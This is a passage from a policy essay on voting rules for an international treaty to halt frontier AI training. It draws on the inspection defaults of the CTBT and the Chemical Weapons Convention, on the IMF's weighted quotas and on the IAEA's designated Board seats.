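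To counter the gradual erosion, the treaty could include a timetable that cuts the limit to a third of its level every year unless the council votes to hold it. These cuts would happen whether or not the research ban was working. Even if the ban stopped progress completely, making cuts unnecessary, the limit would still fall to about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP after four years. Universities and small companies, many of them in states with no seat on the council, would suffer most.

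Tying the limit to measured progress would work better. The November agreement provides for evaluations of models trained with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, partly so that the technical body can track progress made despite the ban. The technical body could use the results to calculate a new limit each year, which would apply unless the council rejected it. States would then dispute the measurements, but a state that wanted a looser limit would have to persuade others that the figure was wrong, whereas under the current drafts it only has to prevent agreement.

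### Starting an inspection

Two treaties have opposite defaults for inspections. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions. According to the unofficial text in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996), at least 30 of its council's 51 members must vote for an inspection, and they must do so within 96 hours of the request. Otherwise, preparations stop. An abstention or absence therefore helps the suspected state as much as a vote against the inspection.

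Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, a requested inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of all council members vote against it within 12 hours. They may do so only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the convention's scope. FDD (2021), an American think tank, puts the council at 41 members, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes. The accuser and the accused can't take part in the decision. If both sit on the council, the inspection goes ahead as long as nine of the other 39 members don't vote against it.

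| Agreement | Council members | If the council can't agree | Smallest group that can prevent an inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTBT | 51 | No inspection | 22, by not voting in favour |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 41 | The inspection proceeds | 31, by voting against |
| September treaty | 15 | No inspection | 6, by staying away |
| November agreement | 2 | No inspection | 1 |

The CTBT rule makes it hard for any group of states to secure an inspection. The treaty divides the council's seats among six regions, and the three largest (Africa, North America and Western Europe, and Latin America and the Caribbean) together hold 29, one short of the 30 votes needed. The requesting and suspected states may join the debate but not vote, so if both sit on the council, 20 of the remaining 49 members can block an inspection.

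The CTBT default changes once an inspection has begun. The inspectors send a progress report within 25 days and carry on unless 26 members vote to stop them. The inspectors need 26 votes in favour to drill or to stay longer than 60 days. If they recommend ending early, the inspection ends unless 34 members vote to continue. A halt regime could also set a different default for each stage, for example by letting inspectors enter a data centre without a vote but requiring one before they examine the code on its machines.

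Scher and colleagues describe their challenge inspections as modelled on the chemical weapons rules, but their consensus requirement reverses the most important of those rules. Under the convention's voting rule, even their two-member council would be far less of an obstacle. Suppose India, which would have no vote on the council, requested an inspection of an American data centre. The United States could not vote, and China alone could not supply the three-quarters of the council needed to block the inspection, so it would proceed.

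This suggests that non-leading states should bargain hard over the default for inspections, perhaps harder than over seats. Most of them would hold a seat on the September council only once every few decades, but they could use the right to an inspection in any year.

The yearly cap of 20 inspections on any one member's territory would need to change, though. If requests succeeded automatically, an ally of the suspected state could use up all 20 in January on sites it knew had no violations. A limit on how many requests each member can make would prevent most of this.

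A favourable default also doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. In the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, no member requested a challenge inspection. A government that makes a request has to accuse another openly, reveal some of its evidence, and risk retaliation. According to FDD, the organisation's staff can't start an investigation of suspicious sites on their own authority. The November agreement is better because its council can consider an inspection based on the technical body's own analysis. A small state that suspected China of cheating might be glad that it didn't have to make the request itself.

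### Deadlock before the regime begins

The CTBT's inspection rule has never operated, because the treaty takes effect only when 44 named states have all ratified it. These states, listed in the Centre for International Law text, took part in the 1996 negotiations and appeared in the IAEA's tables of nuclear power and research reactors. Any of them can hold up the treaty by not ratifying it, including Bangladesh, Peru and Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) as well as the United States, Russia and China.

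At the end of 2023, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty still lacked nine of the ratifications it needs to enter into force. India, Pakistan and North Korea had not signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel had signed without ratifying, and Russia had withdrawn its ratification that year. A preparatory organisation runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations, but nobody can order an inspection because the council that would vote on it doesn't exist yet. The treaty's remedy is weak, since states that have ratified may hold conferences and decide by consensus how to "accelerate the ratification process", but they can't remove a state from the list of those that must ratify.

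Governments negotiated the CTBT in the Conference on Disarmament, a forum in Geneva that now has 65 member states and makes all its decisions by consensus, so it takes no action when members disagree. In 1996 India blocked the finished text, partly because it objected to being on the list of states that had to ratify the treaty before it could take effect. Supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote that September. The list stayed in the text, so India could still stop the treaty from taking effect. The conference produced no other treaty in the following 25 years. For much of that time Pakistan blocked the start of negotiations on a ban on producing fissile material, the explosive core of nuclear weapons.

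A treaty to halt frontier AI should therefore require ratification by only a few named states. The United States and China should be among them, because a halt without either would fail. The Netherlands is a harder case. If it stayed out, the regime would not control the machines that make advanced chips, but if the treaty named it, a single vote in the Dutch parliament could prevent the halt. The treaty could instead take effect once it has been ratified by the two leading states and enough others to cover, say, 90% of the world's chipmaking capacity. The suppliers would then be collectively necessary, but only the very largest could block the treaty alone.

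Consensus would be much less harmful if it applied only to lifting the halt, because a deadlock would then leave the halt in place. But with 191 members, one government could still prolong the halt long after the others considered superintelligence safe, or demand payment for its agreement. A high supermajority requirement would protect the halt nearly as well without giving every member a veto.

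### The objection from consent

Automatic defaults bind states to decisions they never approved. Governments sometimes object even to decisions that have won a vote. Orakhelashvili (2020) reports Russia's complaint that 111 of 193 members had not supported a 2018 decision on chemical weapons investigations. An automatic change to a training limit might take effect without any state having voted for it.

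One reply is that a state accepts the default when it ratifies the treaty. This is convincing for inspections, since a government can read the rule and see what it would involve. It is less convincing for limits that fall by a formula. A government that accepts a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP can't know what the formula will forbid in twenty years, and both drafts make it very hard to leave.

A better reply is that inaction also imposes risks on states. If the limit stays fixed while training becomes cheaper, Malawi faces a growing danger it never agreed to. A drafter has to choose some default, and either choice will affect states that would have preferred the other. Many governments will still resent a new duty more than a risk somebody else creates. Because the treaty needs those governments to ratify it, the objection is a good reason to add safeguards.

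Time limits, such as the thirty-day rule, are the simplest safeguard, but they also set a default outcome. If the measure ends when the time runs out, its opponents only have to wait. Time limits suit inspections better, because inspectors can finish their work in the time allowed. The CTBT gives them 60 days, with an extension of up to 70 more.

Later review is more promising. After an inspection, the council of the Chemical Weapons Convention has to consider whether the requesting state abused its right and, if so, whether that state should bear some of the cost. During the inspection, the inspected state may protect sensitive installations and confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons. The CTBT has stronger penalties when its council rejects or stops an inspection because the request was frivolous or abusive. The council may make the requesting state pay for the preparations,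 or suspend its right to request inspections or to sit on the council. Suspension seems fairer for a halt with many poor members, because the United States could easily afford a groundless accusation and Malawi could not.

The CTBT also has a useful form of appeal for changes to its technical annexes. A change recommended by the council passes unless a member objects within 90 days. An objection sends the change to the assembly, which can approve it by two-thirds of the members voting, whereas an objection to an amendment to the September treaty would defeat it. A non-leading state that disliked a new training limit could therefore force a debate and a vote among all members, but it couldn't veto the limit.

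The CTBT procedure is too slow to copy unchanged. The council has up to 90 days to make its recommendation, members have another 90 to object, and an approved change normally takes effect 180 days later. That adds up to nearly a year, in which training could become three times as efficient. In a halt regime, a tighter limit would have to apply during the appeal, or states would appeal just to gain time.

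None of these safeguards makes it acceptable to punish a state by default. If the council wrongly lowers a limit or sends inspectors to an innocent site, it can correct the mistake with compensation or a later vote. It can't undo a military strike on a data centre, and it may not be able to repair the damage from sanctions. When members can't agree on whether a state has broken the treaty, the default should go no further than extra monitoring.

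## Weighting votes by a quota: the IMF model

Who holds the votes partly determines how often a council falls back on its defaults. The IMF has weighted its votes by economic size since 1944. Its history helps explain why powerful states accept weighted voting and why the initial weights tend to last.

### From economic size to votes

Every IMF member has a quota. According to the Diriyah Guiding Principles, which the IMF (2026) published in April, the quota sets a member's mandatory contribution, guides how much it can borrow and, together with basic votes, determines its voting power. Forethought reproduces the formula that guides the quotas:

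Calculated quota = (0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

Each variable is the member's share of the world total, and the results are scaled to add up to 100%. The GDP variable combines GDP at market exchange rates (60%) and at purchasing power parity (40%), which corrects for price differences between countries. Openness is the total money that crosses the member's border in both directions for trade, income and transfers. Variability measures how much the member's receipts and capital flows change from year to year, and reserves are its holdings of foreign currency and gold.

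The exponent, 0.95, is a compression factor that narrows the gap between large and small members. If one member's total inside the brackets is a thousand times another's, its calculated quota is only about 708 times as large.

The formula doesn't bind anyone. Members negotiate their actual quotas, and old bargains persist. Belgium still has a larger quota than Indonesia, for example.

Each member also receives the same number of basic votes, which make up a little over 5% of the total. Before a reform agreed in 2008, that number was fixed, so basic votes shrank as a share of all votes whenever quotas rose. The reform increased the number and protected that share (IMF 2008). Basic votes double Malawi's share, from 0.03% of quotas to about 0.06% of votes, but it remains very small.

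The quota shares below for individual countries other than the United States come from the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025). Adding basic votes gives their vote shares. The regional figures are rough estimates.

| Member or group | Share of quotas | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 17.43% | 16.5% |
| Japan | 6.47% | 6.1% |
| China | 6.40% | 6.1% |
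| India | 2.75% | 2.6% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | Roughly 4% | Roughly 5% |

Sub-Saharan Africa has about a quarter of the IMF's 191 members, so one vote per state would give the region roughly five times its present voting share.

All members sit on the Board of Governors, which normally meets once a year. An executive board of 25 directors runs the organisation from week to week. In 2020, eight countries, including the United States and China, each had their own director, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *IMF and World Bank decision making and governance* (2020). The other members shared directors in groups called constituencies, and two directors represented 46 sub-Saharan countries. The board has since added a seat, which gave the region a third director.

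An executive director casts all of a constituency's votes as one block. The IMF's *Executive Directors and voting power* (2017) lists Armenia, with 2,752 votes, in the same constituency as Belgium, with 65,571. If Armenia disagreed with its director, its votes would still count towards the director's position.

Even so, a constituency would give a small state someone to lobby at every meeting of a halt council, whereas under the September treaty the state would sit on the council about once every 37 years. A drafter could also let directors split their votes, so that a dissenting member's votes were cast as it wished.

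### Why just over 15% is a veto

The IMF's executive board can take ordinary decisions by a majority of votes cast. Forethought puts the higher thresholds at 70% for investment decisions and 85% for changes to quotas and amendments to the IMF's charter. An amendment also needs the approval of three-fifths of the members, so a few large economies can't rewrite the charter on their own.

When a decision requires 85% of the votes, any member with more than 15% can veto it. The United States has 16.5%, which leaves all the other members together with only 83.5%, and no other member comes close to having a veto.

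Groups of states can also block decisions, as Keynes warned. The original BRICS states (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) together have about 14.2% of the votes, slightly too few to block an amendment. TRT World's *BRICS finance ministers make unified proposal for IMF reforms* lists six newer members, including Saudi Arabia and Indonesia, which bring the total to nearly 19%. If the whole group voted together, it could block any amendment that the United States wanted. For decisions that require a 70% majority, a blocking minority needs more than 30% of the votes, so the United States would need Japan, Germany and France to vote with it.

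The American veto has a margin of only 1.5 percentage points. Pogled.info's *Прагът от 15 процента*, a Bulgarian commentary on the 15% veto threshold, puts the American share of world GDP in 2025 at 14.83% at purchasing power parity, and China's at 19.61%. Quotas based on that measure alone would end the American veto and give China one, but the United States can veto that change.

### Power to pass and power to block

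The Penrose-Banzhaf index offers a rough check on Leech's finding that the 85% rule leaves the United States with little power beyond its veto. If each of the other 190 members tossed a coin to decide its vote, together they would cast on average about 42% of all votes in favour, with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points.

Under a simple majority, the United States is decisive if the other members cast between 33.5% and 50% of all votes in favour, which would happen about three-quarters of the time. India would be decisive about 7% of the time. The United States has around six times India's votes but, by this measure, around ten times its power.

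At an 85% threshold, the American vote can make a proposal pass only if other members cast at least 68.5% of all votes in favour. If each of them voted by coin toss, this would happen less than once in a thousand votes. In an institution that halts frontier AI, a leading state that insisted on 85% for every decision would protect itself from hostile limits but lose most of its chance to get limits tightened.

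Coin tosses are a poor model of a board that usually decides by consensus, as the Bretton Woods Project notes. Members can influence the staff, the agenda and appointments without a vote. GZERO Media's *The IMF has survived Trump’s hostility toward global institutions* reports that the IMF scaled back its work on issues such as climate change under American pressure, and gave its second-highest post to a former chief of staff to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The Congressional Research Service's *China’s Role in the International Financial Institutions* cites studies suggesting that American allies get better terms from international lenders.

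Voting-power indices don't measure the influence of staff, which could be greater in a halt regime than at the IMF. In both MIRI-linked drafts, technical staff propose the training limits. Many of the people qualified for that work live in the leading states, and some have worked for the companies the limits would restrain. A non-leading state may therefore gain more from rules on hiring than from another percentage point of the votes.

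### How changes to the weights stall

The IMF must review its quotas at least every five years. In 2010 its governors approved a reform that doubled total quotas and shifted some quota share towards large emerging economies. It took effect only in January 2016, because the US Congress didn't approve it until December 2015.

The next quota increase came from the 16th General Review in December 2023, when the governors agreed to raise every member's quota by 50%. This left every member's share unchanged, so China and India gained no more say. Context.ph, a Philippine news site, reports that many members would also have supported a realignment of shares.

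Even this neutral increase has stalled. It takes effect only when members with 85% of the quotas have consented in writing. By 29 October 2025, 132 members with 72.78% had done so. The 59 that had not consented held the other 27.22%, including the United States with 17.43% of the total. If every member except the United States had consented, the total would have reached 82.57%, still short of 85%. The United States can therefore block the increase without voting against it, because the increase can't take effect until Congress acts.

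The executive board has repeatedly extended the deadline for members to consent to quota increases, most recently to 15 November 2026, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026). On 14 October, Bessent said the United States was still working to secure congressional approval, according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026). Three days later, ministers and central bankers meeting in Bangkok urged members to finish the process. China's central bank governor asked for a new formula, a timetable and meaningful changes in shares, according to TMTPost's *中国人民银行行长潘功胜出席第54届国际货币与金融委员会会议*.

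Realignment now depends on the 17th review. Under the Diriyah principles, quotas should better reflect members' positions in the world economy while protecting the poorest members' shares, but no single review should make excessive changes. Members have agreed to develop a new formula but have not agreed on what is wrong with the old one. Nordquist and Christoph (2024), in *Governance Reforms of the Bretton Woods Institutions*, expect members to see the 17th review as illegitimate if it ends in 2028 without changing vote shares. They say one obstacle is American and Japanese reluctance to enlarge China's role. Japan's quota share is only 0.07 percentage points larger than China's, so almost any realignment would drop Japan to third place.

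IMF quota shares stay in place until members with 85% of the voting power agree to change them, which favours states that did well in the last allocation. The same rule in a halt regime could preserve the first allocation for the entire halt. The ranking of AI powers can change much faster than the ranking of economies. For example, if a third state reached the frontier after votes were allocated but before the halt began, it might spend decades with votes that reflected its earlier, weaker position.

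### What an AI quota could count

A halt regime could weight votes by a quota, as the IMF does, but calculate the quota from different variables. The IMF gives the most votes to the states that supply most of its money, and they have an interest in careful lending. A quota based on AI capability would instead give the most votes to the states that the halt restrains most, rather as if the IMF's largest borrowers had the most say over its loans.

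The incentives deserve as much attention as the resulting shares, because governments will change their behaviour to win votes.

| Basis for votes | How a state could gain votes | Who starts ahead | Effect on the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed AI chips | Buy or build more chips | Leading states and hosts of large data centres | Rewards expansion |
| Contribution to the budget | Pay more | Rich states | Funds inspections, but lets states buy influence |
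| Population | Almost nothing a government would do for votes | India and China | Neutral |
| Chips under monitoring | Declare chips and admit inspectors, or buy more and register them | States with many chips to declare | Rewards compliance, but also expansion unless the rule excludes new chips |

#### Installed chips

Commodity organisations have long weighted votes by exports and imports, partly because such figures are easy to define. Chips look like a similarly objective measure, but acquiring more of them could endanger people in a way that exporting more coffee does not.

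Weighting votes by installed AI chips rewards states for acquiring more of what the halt tries to control. If a state with 5% of the world's chips doubled its stock while nobody else bought any, its share would rise to about 9.5%. Other states would anticipate this and buy chips too. If every state doubled its stock, the votes would stay the same, but the world would have twice as many chips, ready for use if the halt collapsed.

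Counting only the chips that existed on a fixed date removes this incentive. The date must already have passed when negotiators announce it, or states will stock up before it arrives. The IMF did something similar in its 16th review, when its governors voted in December on a consent rule based on quotas as of 7 November. However, a fixed count preserves the lead of whoever bought the most chips in the race before the halt.

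#### Contributions to the budget

Weighting votes by contributions at least rewards something the regime needs. Forethought gives the example of ITER, an international project to develop fusion energy, where votes follow contributions. The European Union has about 45% of the vote, and the other members have about 10% each.

Inspections cost much less than AI development, however, so votes could be very cheap. If the regime spent $1 billion a year, 1% of the votes would cost $10 million, roughly the price of 320 H100 chips in 2025. A leading state could buy a blocking minority for less than the cost of a large data centre. To prevent this, the regime would need to set each member's dues by its ability to pay and give no votes for voluntary gifts.

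The IMF already separates some financial contributions from voting weight. Japan provides 18.39% of the credit in one of the IMF's supplementary lending pools, nearly three times its share of the quotas, but this doesn't increase its quota. The Standard's *China's funding of development institutions is up sharply* reports that Beijing has increased its funding for development institutions tenfold since 2010, but Western officials have held back changes that would raise its voting power at the IMF and World Bank.

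Assessed dues would make the quota mostly a measure of wealth. But they would also give the regime the penalty that the September treaty lacks, because a member that stopped paying could lose its votes. The rule should count money received, not money promised, because the US Congress can take a long time to approve a payment.

#### Population

Population is the hardest of the four measures to manipulate, and it fits a danger that threatens everyone. It would also reverse the present balance. India and China each have about 17% or 18% of the world's people, and the United States has about 4%. At an 85% threshold, India and China could each block a decision alone and the United States couldn't, so Washington would almost certainly refuse to weight votes this way.

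Stronger compression would help a little. An exponent of 0.5, the square root of population, would give India about twice the American weight, compared with more than four times without compression. Small states would also gain, since Malawi's weight would shrink much less than India's.

#### Chips under monitoring

Weighting votes by the number of chips a state has placed under monitoring would reward states for cooperating with inspectors, but it would also reward them for buying new chips and registering them.

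A narrower rule could give votes only for chips that existed on the fixed date and are now either in a monitored building or confirmed destroyed by inspectors. Suppose two states each had 100,000 chips on that date. One registers all of them, and the other registers 60,000 and hides the rest. The second state gets 60% of the first state's chip votes, and it can catch up only by revealing the hidden chips, because new chips earn no votes.

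This rule has its own problems. The technical staff who keep the register would indirectly decide how many votes each state gets, and either leading state could veto their decisions under the November agreement. Malawi would get almost no votes, and the Netherlands would get few for ASML unless the rule gave similar credit for monitored chipmaking equipment. The leading states would start far ahead, though they would have to submit their chips to inspection to use that advantage.

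A reasonable quota might combine assessed dues, population and registered chips from the fixed date. Dues and population could update automatically every few years unless a large majority objected, so no state could keep an old share by doing nothing. The chip count would change only when states registered chips or inspectors removed them from the register for violations.

The share of basic votes might matter more than the exact mix. With the IMF's current quotas, raising basic votes above about 14% of the total would push the United States below 15% of the vote and end its veto over decisions that require 85%. In a halt regime with 191 members, 150 of which had almost no quota, those 150 could together block such decisions once basic votes exceeded about 19%. Setting basic votes at 17% could therefore deny a veto both to a leading state with the American quota and to the 150 smallest members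 as a group.

A high threshold could also fall over time. Forethought describes an early rule at Intelsat, the satellite organisation, that important decisions needed the American votes plus 12.5% from other members, which required some European support. After 60 days the 12.5% dropped to 8.5%, which the United States could get without Europe. The rule gave European members time to bargain but no permanent veto. A halt council could similarly require 85% for a new training limit and 70% after 60 days, when a state with 16.5% of the votes could no longer block it alone. This delay would be far too long for decisions on challenge inspections.

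### The case for weighting, and its limits

Powerful states seem more willing to stay in organisations where they have more votes. GZERO Media reports that President Trump withdrew the United States from 66 international bodies early in his second term but kept it in the IMF. Forethought suggests that the International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the ocean floor, failed to attract the United States because it had no weighted voting. These cases are suggestive at best. The IMF also gives the United States influence over countries in financial crises, which would be a good reason to remain a member under many voting rules.

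Some smaller states accept weighted voting too. Britain and the Netherlands joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank with about 3% and 1% of the votes. But a bank offers its members contracts, loans and a return on their money, while a non-leading state in a halt regime would mostly be accepting restrictions. Forethought itself asks whether states accept weighting only in lenders or in institutions whose members make large contributions.

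Supporters of weighting can also argue that those who bear the cost should decide. A lower training limit could wipe out billions of dollars of American and Chinese investment, and extra votes would protect both countries from the hostile coalitions that Aarne and Petrie fear.

The argument for giving more votes to states that bear more of the cost works fairly well in the IMF, where the largest shareholders have the most money at risk. It works less well for a halt. If superintelligence is as dangerous as the halt's supporters believe, a training run in California could kill people in Malawi, and no quota based on chips or money accounts for that larger risk. If the danger is much smaller, the leading states are bearing the cost of a needless halt and have a stronger claim to extra votes. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how large the risk is, which is the question members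 would be voting on.

Weighting votes by existing capability also rewards states for having raced, because the leaders would get the most votes for building the most dangerous systems. The halt would then protect them from competitors. France might accept a smaller vote than the United States if it could hope to catch up, as China has tried to do in the IMF. Under a halt, it would have to accept the smaller vote without the chance to enlarge it by competing.

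## Reserving seats for technology leaders: the IAEA model

The IAEA also favours the states that lead in nuclear technology, but it gives them reserved seats instead of extra votes. Its Board of Governors has 35 members with one vote each. Thirteen hold designated seats, and the General Conference, the assembly of all member states, elects the other 22. On a halt council built this way, France's vote would count as much as the United States' vote if France had a seat.

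### Filling the 35 seats

Article VI of the IAEA Statute sets out the procedure, which starts again every year.

1. At least sixty days before the General Conference, the outgoing Board designates the ten members that are "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". Producing source materials, chiefly uranium and thorium, counts towards this.
2. The Statute divides the world into eight regions. If none of the ten is in a region, the Board also designates the most advanced member there.
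3. The General Conference elects 20 members by region: five from Latin America, four each from Western Europe and Africa, three from Eastern Europe, two from the Middle East and South Asia, and one each from the Far East and from South East Asia and the Pacific.
4. The conference then fills two floating seats, each open to candidates from three regions.

There are thirteen designated seats because three regions currently have no member in the top ten. That number isn't in the Statute, and if a Latin American state displaced a European one from the ten, there would be only twelve.

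Designated members serve for one year, but the Board can designate them again indefinitely. Elected members serve for two years and must then sit out a term. The conference elects half of them each year. In September 2025 it elected eleven, including Belgium, Saudi Arabia and Togo (IAEA, 2025). The agency has about 180 members, so if those without a designated seat took equal turns, each would serve about once every 15 years. That interval is much shorter than the 37 years under the September treaty, mainly because the Board is larger.

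### Presence without a veto

The Board takes most decisions by a majority of members present and voting, but decisions on the budget require two-thirds. The table assumes that all 35 members vote.

| Decision | Votes needed | Could the 22 elected members pass it alone? | Could the 13 designated members block it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most matters, including a finding that a state broke the rules | 18 | Yes | No |
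| The budget | 24 | No, they would be two votes short | Yes |

A designated seat guarantees that a state can hear the evidence, speak and vote at every meeting, but it doesn't give the state a veto. The quorum is 24, so the designated members could stop the Board from acting if they all stayed away, but so could any twelve other members.

The Statute also lets a simple majority decide which further questions need a two-thirds majority. That decision can determine the outcome. Fischer's *History of the IAEA* records an example, though it doesn't make this point. In June 1987 the Board was considering whether to recommend suspending South Africa, then under apartheid. It first decided, over Western objections, that a simple majority was enough, then recommended suspension by 22 votes to 12, with one abstention. A two-thirds majority of the 34 votes cast would have required 23, so the recommendation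 would have failed by one vote. A halt treaty should fix its thresholds in the text, or members will argue about them during a dispute.

The two-thirds requirement has also made it hard to choose the agency's head. In 1981 most Western states supported a West German candidate and most developing countries supported a Filipino. Fischer recounts that the Soviet Union and its allies kept both below two-thirds. The Board settled on Hans Blix of Sweden only on the conference's closing day. A halt council could easily split the same way over its chief inspector.

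### The votes on Iran

Iran has been the hardest test of the Board's rules. It is a party to the NPT and must accept safeguards, the agency's system of inspections and nuclear accounting.

| Vote | Decision | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | Iran had not complied with its safeguards agreement | 22 | 1 | 12 |
| February 2006 | Report Iran to the UN Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 |
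| June 2025 | Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement | 19 | 3 | 11 |

In 2005, India, Ghana, Peru and Singapore voted with the Western states. Venezuela voted against, and Russia, China, Brazil and South Africa were among those that abstained. Five months later, Russia, China, India, Brazil and Egypt supported the report to the Security Council. Cuba, Syria and Venezuela opposed it, and Indonesia and South Africa were among those that abstained.

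In June 2025, Russia and China voted against the resolution, along with Burkina Faso, but it passed. Argentina, Colombia, Ecuador and Morocco voted in favour. India, Brazil, South Africa, Egypt and Indonesia abstained, and two members did not vote. Even if every abstaining state had voted against the resolution, it would have passed by 19 to 14.

The 2025 resolution would have failed under some stricter rules. The CTBT requires about 59% of its whole council to approve an inspection, which on a board of 35 would be 21 votes, two more than the resolution won. Under the consensus rule in the agreement by Scher and colleagues, a single objection would have defeated it.

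Non-leading states did not vote as a bloc in any of the three votes on Iran. This is mildly reassuring for leading states that fear hostile coalitions, but Iran was not a leading state. The NPT requires comprehensive safeguards only from states without nuclear weapons, so the Board has never had to decide whether the United States or China had broken such an agreement. A halt council would have to be ready to make that kind of decision about leading states.

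### Where the Security Council takes over

After finding a violation, the Board must call on the state to correct it and report the matter to all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. If the state doesn't comply, the Board can cut off the agency's assistance and demand the return of materials. It can also recommend that the General Conference suspend the state's membership rights, which requires a two-thirds vote of the Conference. These penalties are mild for a state that gets little help from the agency.

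Only the Security Council can authorise force or impose sanctions that bind every UN member, and any of its five permanent members can veto either. In December 2006 it voted unanimously to impose sanctions on Iran. In 2025 Russia and China could not stop the Board's finding, but they could have vetoed new sanctions. Britain, France and Germany instead used a clause from the 2015 nuclear deal, under which old sanctions returned unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. This meant that a veto could not block their return. The Council did not vote to keep them lifted, and the sanctions returned that September.

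Israel began bombing Iran the day after the June vote, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites later that month. The Board had no say in either decision. In June 2026 the agency's head told the Board that conflict in the region had damaged the safeguards regime (IAEA, 2026).

If a halt council relied on the Security Council for enforcement, the United States could veto any response to a majority finding that it had broken the limits. The halt regime would therefore need its own penalties. The most useful would be stopping deliveries of AI chips and chipmaking machines, because the exporting states could do this without the Security Council.

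A leading state without a veto can also walk out. In 1982 the IAEA's General Conference rejected the credentials of Israel's delegation, a year after Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor. The decisive amendment first failed on a tied vote, then passed by one vote after the conference's president accepted a late vote from Madagascar. The United States, the agency's largest contributor, stopped taking part until the following February, when Blix confirmed that Israel was still a full member. The agency could survive a few months without the United States, but an absence that long during a halt might leave American data centres without inspectors.

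### Deciding who is most advanced

The Statute doesn't define "most advanced", and attempts to do so have failed. Mayhew (2026), in *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, traces these attempts through the agency's archives. While states were negotiating the Statute in 1956, Egypt argued that any country claiming superiority in atomic energy should prove it. In 1988 a working group compared six ways to allocate the seats, including by population, nuclear power, research and financial contributions. It concluded that no single factor was enough. In the 1990s an expert group nearly agreed on the criteria, but not on how much weight to give each.

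Without a definition, the outgoing Board decides, and its reasons can be political. South Africa held the designated seat for Africa until 1977. The General Conference resolution *Designation of Members to the Board of Governors* (1976) asked the Board to review South Africa's designation, arguing that the apartheid government could not represent Africa and had no nuclear cooperation with the rest of the continent. South Africa replied in *A Communication from the Delegate of South Africa* (1976) that the Board could consider only technology, source materials and location. In 1977 the Board designated Egypt instead.

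Under the wording of the Statute, South Africa had a stronger claim to the seat than Egypt, which was almost certainly less advanced. South Africa mined uranium on a large scale and, as Fischer notes, later built six nuclear warheads. The historian Gabrielle Hecht uses South Africa's part in the agency's early years to argue that the IAEA never separated technology from politics in practice.

The Board's defenders can reply that the holder of a regional seat is supposed to be technically advanced and also to speak for its region, which South Africa could not do. The exclusion also ended, and South Africa was a designated member again by the time it chaired the Board in 2016–17, according to MyPressportal's *South Africa successfully concludes its term as Chair* (2017). This defence is decent for the regional seats, but it doesn't apply to the top ten, who represent only themselves.

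The Board has treated Russia differently, designating it again in June 2026 despite the war in Ukraine. The European Union (2026) called Russia's conduct unacceptable for a designated member, but acknowledged that the decision rested on the technical criterion in Article VI. This seems the better precedent for a halt. The main reason to seat a state with dangerous technology is to keep it involved in the inspections, and that reason still holds when the state behaves badly elsewhere. The agency's head made a similar point in 1979, when delegates disputed South Africa's credentials. According to the IAEA record, he reminded them that the agency was inspecting the country's only operating reactor.

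### Members without a region

Twelve IAEA members belong to no regional group and therefore can't stand for election to the Board. The groups decide whom to admit. Mayhew describes how Kazakhstan, the world's largest uranium producer, tried for more than thirty years to join one. Before the 2025 conference, Kazakhstan announced that it would contest the Far East's seat against the Philippines, whose turn it was. After hurried negotiations, the Far East group admitted Kazakhstan.

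Israel's difficulty goes back to the agency's founding. JTA's *Israel protests naming of Egyptian to atomic energy organization* reported Israel's objection that an Arab governor would never represent its interests. Arab states later opposed Israel's admission to the group for the Middle East and South Asia.

States without a region can still get a seat if the Board designates them among the ten most advanced members, but this helps very few of them. Even South Africa, which benefits from a designated seat, supports reform. Its ambassador, Molekane (2023), called in *Restoration of Sovereign Equality in the IAEA* for modernising institutions created before Africa's liberation.

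A halt treaty could avoid the problem by assigning each state to a region when it joins. A supporters' group for the excluded states has suggested instead that a regional group lose one of its nominations if it leaves an application unanswered. Some remedy is necessary, because Kazakhstan waited thirty years, and a halt could begin and end in that time.

### The 1999 amendment

As more states joined the IAEA, a smaller share of them had seats on the Board. The Board had 23 seats for 60 members in 1957 and 34 for 103 in 1973, and it now has 35 for about 180. In 1999 the General Conference approved an amendment that would raise designated seats to 18 and elected seats to 25, for a total of 43, but it is still not in force.

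Two-thirds of the members must ratify the amendment before it can take effect. By 2025, 68 had done so, out of the 120 required. The requirement was only 96 in 2007, but it rises as new states join. Only eight members ratified between 2017 and 2025. At that rate, the other 52 ratifications would take about half a century, even if no more states joined.

In addition to ratification, the Board must adopt a list that places every member in a region, and the General Conference must confirm it, in both cases by 90% of those voting. This requirement was partly a concession to Arab states that didn't want Israel placed in their group. Diplomats gave Mayhew conflicting accounts of whether a draft list exists.

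Some members see little wrong with the smaller Board. In the 1980s the United States argued that a 44-member Board would cost more, find it harder to reach consensus and begin to act like a legislature. That worry is reasonable for a body that may have to order inspections within days. But the resistance was selective. In 1984, after seven years of deadlock over elected seats, the Board agreed without discussion to add a designated seat for China, which had just joined the IAEA. A halt council would probably add a seat for a new AI power just as quickly, while states such as Malawi kept waiting for elected seats.

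Earlier amendments took effect much faster. The amendment that guaranteed Africa and the Middle East three elected seats took less than two years, from 1961 to 1963. Its history also shows why non-leading states should get such guarantees in writing. Some negotiators of the Statute believed they had an informal understanding that the region would get one of three floating seats. The first conference in 1957 ignored it and passed over Morocco. In 1961 the conference approved the amendment and then again elected no African state. The Board could offer Ghana and Tunisia only non-voting observer places.

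A halt treaty could make enlargement of its board automatic. Spain proposed this for the IAEA in 1982, with a formula that set the number of Board seats by dividing the total membership by an agreed number. The Board would then have grown as states joined, without a new amendment each time.

### Designated seats on an AI council

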